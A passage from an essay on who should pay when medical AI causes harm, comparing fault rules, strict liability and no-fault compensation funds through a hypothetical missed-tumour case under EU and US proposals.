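In 2022, the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue people whose fault led an AI system to do harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right said that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house.

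That comparison supports a rule the EU already has, since the new product directive makes software companies liable much as it does the makers of chargers. Van Sparrentak also wants a new law to cover testing. Her argument is stronger there, because the product directive applies only to products that companies have put on the market or into service. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the Parliament, about the gaps that the withdrawal left.

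However, the withdrawn directive would not have helped the widow. It would have made fault easier to prove, but nobody was at fault in her case.

### Proposals for AI

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) divides the options for dealing with harm by AI agents into three. The stick is ordinary liability, the carrot is immunity for companies that accept safeguards such as outside audits, and the net is a no-fault fund.

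Several recent American proposals would increase AI developers' liability. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports on the CLAIM Act, a bill by Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) goes further and compares the most advanced AI models to abnormally dangerous activities. Anyone who carries on such an activity must pay for the harm it causes, even if they were not at fault and their product was not defective. This rule could be right for a model that might cause a catastrophe, but it is a poor fit for a program that reads chest scans, because using the program makes most patients safer.

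Sie argues in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* that tort law exists to let people hold those who wronged them to account. If no one breached a duty to the patient, no one legally wronged her, and she has no claim, however badly hurt she is. Sie admits that this seems harsh, and instead proposes a fund for injuries from medical AI, modelled on the one for vaccines.

Sparrow and Hatherley say that perhaps nobody did wrong. Sie adds that, if so, nobody should lose a lawsuit, but the patient should still get some money. His account of the law is disputable, since courts have long made blameless people pay for some kinds of harm. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that strict liability rests on the idea that someone who is allowed to do something risky for their own purposes should also bear the loss if it goes wrong. A company can pay on that basis even if it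 did not wrong the patient.

Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, proposes a state-backed fund to compensate people injured in "regulatory sandboxes", in which governments relax some rules so that companies can test new products under supervision. Tran argues that a government which designs and supervises such a test helps create the risk, and so has a duty to make sure injured people are compensated. This is a good argument in the case of Utah, which agreed not to enforce some of its rules against the company whose AI renews prescriptions. It is weaker for an ordinary product that a regulator has merely approved. Tran leaves open whether the fund should replace lawsuits or exist alongside them. The choice matters because a fund that replaced lawsuits would protect careless companies as well as careful ones.

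Brookings' *Navigating the future* proposes a fund for accidents involving autonomous vehicles, partly because uncertainty about liability may discourage insurers and small manufacturers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) examines existing schemes, including those for vaccines and nuclear accidents, for ideas about AI harm that crosses borders.

### One death under three rules

Suppose the widow lives in the EU, the hospital bought the program under the new directive, and her husband's death cost the family €200,000.

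Under a fault rule, she has to show that the company, the hospital or the physician was careless. None of them was, so she loses and has to cover the €200,000 herself, and perhaps legal costs too.

Under strict liability with the development-risk defence, the widow doesn't have to show carelessness, but she has to show that the program was defective. A court may well find that it was, because it missed a tumour the size of a plum. If the tumour had been faint, the company could more easily have replied that its program misses fewer tumours than radiologists do and that no one is entitled to expect perfection. Even if the court finds a defect, the company can argue that no one could have discovered the problem with the clip. If the court agrees, she again bears the loss.

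If a radiologist in Lisbon had published a report of the problem two months before the scan, the defence would probably fail and the company would have to pay, even if nobody there had read the report. A strict court might reject the defence even without such a report, because anyone could have discovered the problem by running the program on a scan with that kind of clip in it. The company isn't to blame, because it had no reason to try this, but the defence legally depends only on whether the defect could have been found.

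A no-fault fund pays the widow if she shows that the program missed the tumour and that earlier treatment would probably have saved her husband. It pays whether or not anyone could have known about the clip.

| Rule | What the widow receives | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Nothing | The widow |
| Strict liability, if the defence succeeds | Nothing | The widow |
| Strict liability, if the defence fails | €200,000 | The company, and its customers through higher prices |
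| No-fault fund | €200,000 | Everyone who pays into the fund |

The fund looks like the best of these for her, but it would be much more expensive than a fund for drug allergies. Penicillin tablets cause anaphylaxis in one in 255,000 courses, so a fund paying €200,000 per case would need about 78 cents per course. If a hospital read 50,000 chest scans a year with the program and missed 20 tumours, paying the same amount for each miss would require €4 million, or €80 per scan. Many missed tumours do less harm than this, but even a quarter of that amount, €20, would be a heavy charge on each scan.

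A fund that paid only for the program's mistakes would also be unfair to patients whose tumours were missed by radiologists. Before the hospital bought the program, its radiologists missed 35 tumours a year, and patients got nothing if the radiologist had been careful. If the fund charged hospitals only for the program's mistakes, hospitals could save money by going back to radiologists, and more patients would die. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, recommend "tech neutrality" in the law partly to avoid such perverse incentives. A neutral fund would pay for serious missed tumours whether a person or a program missed them.

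Alternatively, the fund could pay only for strange failures, such as the one caused by the clip, and not for mistakes within the program's known miss rate. That would cost less, and would be somewhat like Japan's exclusion of cancer drugs. But no one could list such failures in advance, the way the American vaccine program lists anaphylaxis in a table, so officials would have to investigate each one. Families would then face some of the arguments about what was foreseeable that the fund was supposed to spare them.

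### Whether money closes the gap

Burton and colleagues distinguish the responsibility gap from a liability gap, in which victims bear losses that someone else should pay for. A compensation fund can close the liability gap without affecting the responsibility gap. If the fund pays the widow €200,000, the physician and the developer are as blameless as before. Simpson and Müller similarly point out that strict legal liability does not imply blame.

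For this reason Goetze thinks strict liability solves the wrong problem. It doesn't show how people should treat a developer who has had to pay, or whether she deserves credit when her system does good. It also varies from country to country, and the law in a given country may be unjust. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a statute can settle who is morally responsible. But the widow also needs money for rent, which an apology doesn't give her.

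The feeling that somebody must be to blame for the missed tumour may also come partly from a system that pays only when somebody is at fault. Under that rule, a family that needs money has to accuse somebody, and the people they accuse have good reason to keep quiet. If the family can get the money without proving fault, they have less need to blame anyone, and the physician can explain what happened with less fear that the explanation will be used in court.

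If a fund replaces lawsuits, nobody may find out whether anyone was careless. The legal scholar Horvath argues that information about the risks of medical devices is expensive to produce, and that lawsuits by injured patients can give manufacturers a reason to produce it. He thinks American courts are making this less and less likely. His study is about comment k, but such a fund could have the same effect, because a company might pay its levy every year and never investigate why its program failed.

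A fund for AI injuries should therefore investigate serious failures, publish its findings, and be able to recover its money from a company that turns out to have been negligent. The widow would be paid first, and if the investigators later found an old email in which an engineer had warned about surgical clips, she would also have someone to blame.
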